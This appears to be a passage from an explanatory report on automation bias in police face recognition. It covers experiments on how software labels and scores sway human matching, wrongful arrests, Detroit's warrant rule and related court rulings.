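Automation bias may explain why people who know that a tool is unreliable still rely on it. In one of the clearest demonstrations, in 2012, researchers shuffled computer-generated lists of possible fingerprint matches and gave them to working fingerprint examiners. The examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

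Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, looked for a similar effect with faces. They gave 376 paid volunteers in Maryland a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of photographs and asked whether each pair showed the same person. They later excluded 33 who had misjudged pairs of celebrities. One group saw only the photographs. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or of another human. Each pair was labelled "same person" in some booklets and "different people" in others.

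| | Label: "same person" | No label | Label: "different people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of different people wrongly judged to be the same | 25% | 19% | 17% |
| Pairs of the same person correctly judged to be the same | 72% | 70% | 66% |

The labels changed how willing volunteers were to declare a match, but had no clear effect on how well they could tell faces apart. A general warning might work the same way. If it makes officers more cautious, they will accept fewer false matches but also fewer true ones. That could still be worthwhile where a false match puts someone in jail.

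Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgment than a computer's. So part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to any earlier opinion. Volunteers also accepted nearly one in five pairs of strangers as the same person when they saw no label (middle column), which is worrying for anyone who relies on a human check.

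Stewart and Kukucka's experiment, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025), came closer to what a detective sees. The 149 participants compared a picture of a criminal with three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. None of the three was the criminal, and participants could answer "none of them". In one task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score, and in the other, a line of biography.

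| Detail shown with the face | Average similarity rating (1 to 7) | Share of those who picked someone |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Past convictions for similar crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time of the crime | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Served in the Coast Guard | 3.14 | 22.6% |

A high score made participants think a face looked more like the criminal's, but did not make them more likely to pick it. Engel and Grgić-Hlača found the same split when they tested a warning instead of a score. The biographies did affect the choice, and a supposed criminal record roughly doubled a candidate's share of the picks. That matters for systems that search mug shots, like the one in St. Louis, because everyone in such a database has been in trouble with the police before.

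The two tasks are hard to compare because the first used only White men's faces and the second only Black men's, while most participants were White. Many participants were also not paying much attention, as only 21 made fewer than two mistakes on six simple statements about what they had seen. Inattention could explain why more than a quarter of those who picked someone chose a man who was in prison at the time of the crime. Stewart and Kukucka argue that inattention tends to weaken such effects, so the real bias may be larger.

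Neither of the face experiments tested a warning, but they show what a warning has to overcome. All three studies used lay people who had no suspect to catch, no supervisor and no victim waiting for news. Those pressures could make people more careful or less careful. An officer who might have to defend an arrest in court has more reason to be careful than Stewart and Kukucka's volunteers, who earned $2.65.

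The experiments don't show how warnings affect deliberate misuse, because their participants were trying to get the right answer. The officers who tracked former partners through licence-plate readers understood what the plate data meant, and they would have learned little from a printed reminder of the rules.

### Training, and hiding the score

Training is an alternative to written notices, but the research that Stewart and Kukucka review found that its benefits for face matching were small and inconsistent. Professional examiners still make errors about 30% of the time in simulated searches, although they seem to declare matches more cautiously than novices, which gives innocent people some protection. In another study, misleading information swayed experienced crime-scene investigators as much as it swayed students.

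Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020 over stolen watches after a trained examiner picked his photograph out of hundreds of possible matches. She later testified that she had "loved" the thickness of his lips and the growth pattern of his facial hair. The Michigan State Police said that it relies on investigators to corroborate the leads it sends them, so each side could rely on the other to catch a mistake.

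Few users have had training. A 2023 federal review found that only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed a formal course, and that untrained staff in seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

Stewart and Kukucka would rather change what the user sees. The software could hide its scores and the candidates' records, and show the faces in random order. The examiner would record a decision before learning the score, and a second examiner would check it without knowing the first one's decision. They also suggest adding faces of people who could not be guilty, such as people who died before the crime. If an examiner picks one of them, the office learns of the mistake at once, and after enough searches it can estimate how often its examiners are wrong.

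One of their proposals is to warn users that the criminal may not be among the candidates, a practice borrowed from eyewitness research. This warning is more promising than the Wisconsin cautions because it comes just before the choice and addresses one specific mistake. In the researchers' own experiment, 74% of participants picked an innocent man in one task and 57% did in the other.

Software can also enforce a condition instead of just stating it in a manual. The St. Louis manual required a high-quality image, but the program accepted a picture of a man in a hood and mask. If it had rejected the picture, Shute would have had no list of names to choose from.

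### Detroit's rule on warrants

Detroit has replaced advice with a rule that police must follow before they request an arrest warrant. In June 2024 the city settled Robert Williams's lawsuit for $300,000 and agreed that police would collect independent evidence against anyone identified by face-recognition software before requesting a warrant. Yu and Wessler write that officers may no longer request one based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo line-up, and that Indiana has put a similar protection into state law.

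This closes the gap that the words "sole basis" leave open, because it names the weak combination. Applied to earlier cases from other places, the rule would probably have stopped most of these arrests:

| Person arrested | Evidence besides the match | Would Detroit's rule have stopped the warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Gatlin, Missouri | A line-up | Yes |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | A line-up | Yes |
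| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma | Detectives' own comparison of the photographs | Yes, unless police treated the comparison as independent |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland | Confirmation by a probation officer, who later retracted it | Perhaps not |

Sawyer's case shows how the rule could fail. A probation officer who knew him appeared to confirm the match, and police could have presented that as independent evidence. According to the Washington Post, police had pressured the probation officer into confirming it.

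The known cases do not yet show whether the rule works. Detroit police arrested three of the 14 people whom Yu and Wessler name, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none since the settlement. But Detroit had already gone 16 months without a known case before it settled, and such arrests can take years to become public, as Kimberlee Williams's 2021 arrest did. Detroit could provide better evidence by publishing how many matches lead to a warrant request and what other evidence officers attach to each request.

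The rule also depends on the judge or prosecutor knowing that software was involved. The complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified". According to the ACLU, police in Dillon's case did not tell the court that an employee had described the suspect as a regular at a restaurant some 300 miles from Dillon's home, or that licence-plate readers had no record of his car nearby. Clearview AI, a large supplier, prints a disclaimer on its search results, but a judge sees it only if the police pass it on. ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* describes a murder case in which Cleveland police requested a search warrant without disclosing their use of face recognition. The trial judge threw out the evidence they found, and prosecutors appealed.

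Courts may now supply part of the pressure that warnings lack. Under the Kentucky League of Cities' template policy (2025), a match "does not by itself establish probable cause", the standard for an arrest. In Osorio's lawsuit, federal judge S. Chad Meredith took much the same position on constitutional grounds, ruling on 6 November 2026 that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech, *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed*, 2026). He refused to dismiss the case or, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law.

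The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided whether he is liable. Osorio's complaint alleges that the Florence police already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. If so, the policy did not prevent the arrest, but it gave Osorio's lawyers a standard for judging the detective's conduct. Other departments face larger claims. Angela Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, is suing for $10 million, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026).

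Meredith also saw "good reason" to think that nobody would have issued the warrant for Osorio if the detective had fully explained how he identified him. A compulsory question about face recognition on the warrant form would prompt that explanation, and an officer who then left out the search would be making a false statement to a judge.
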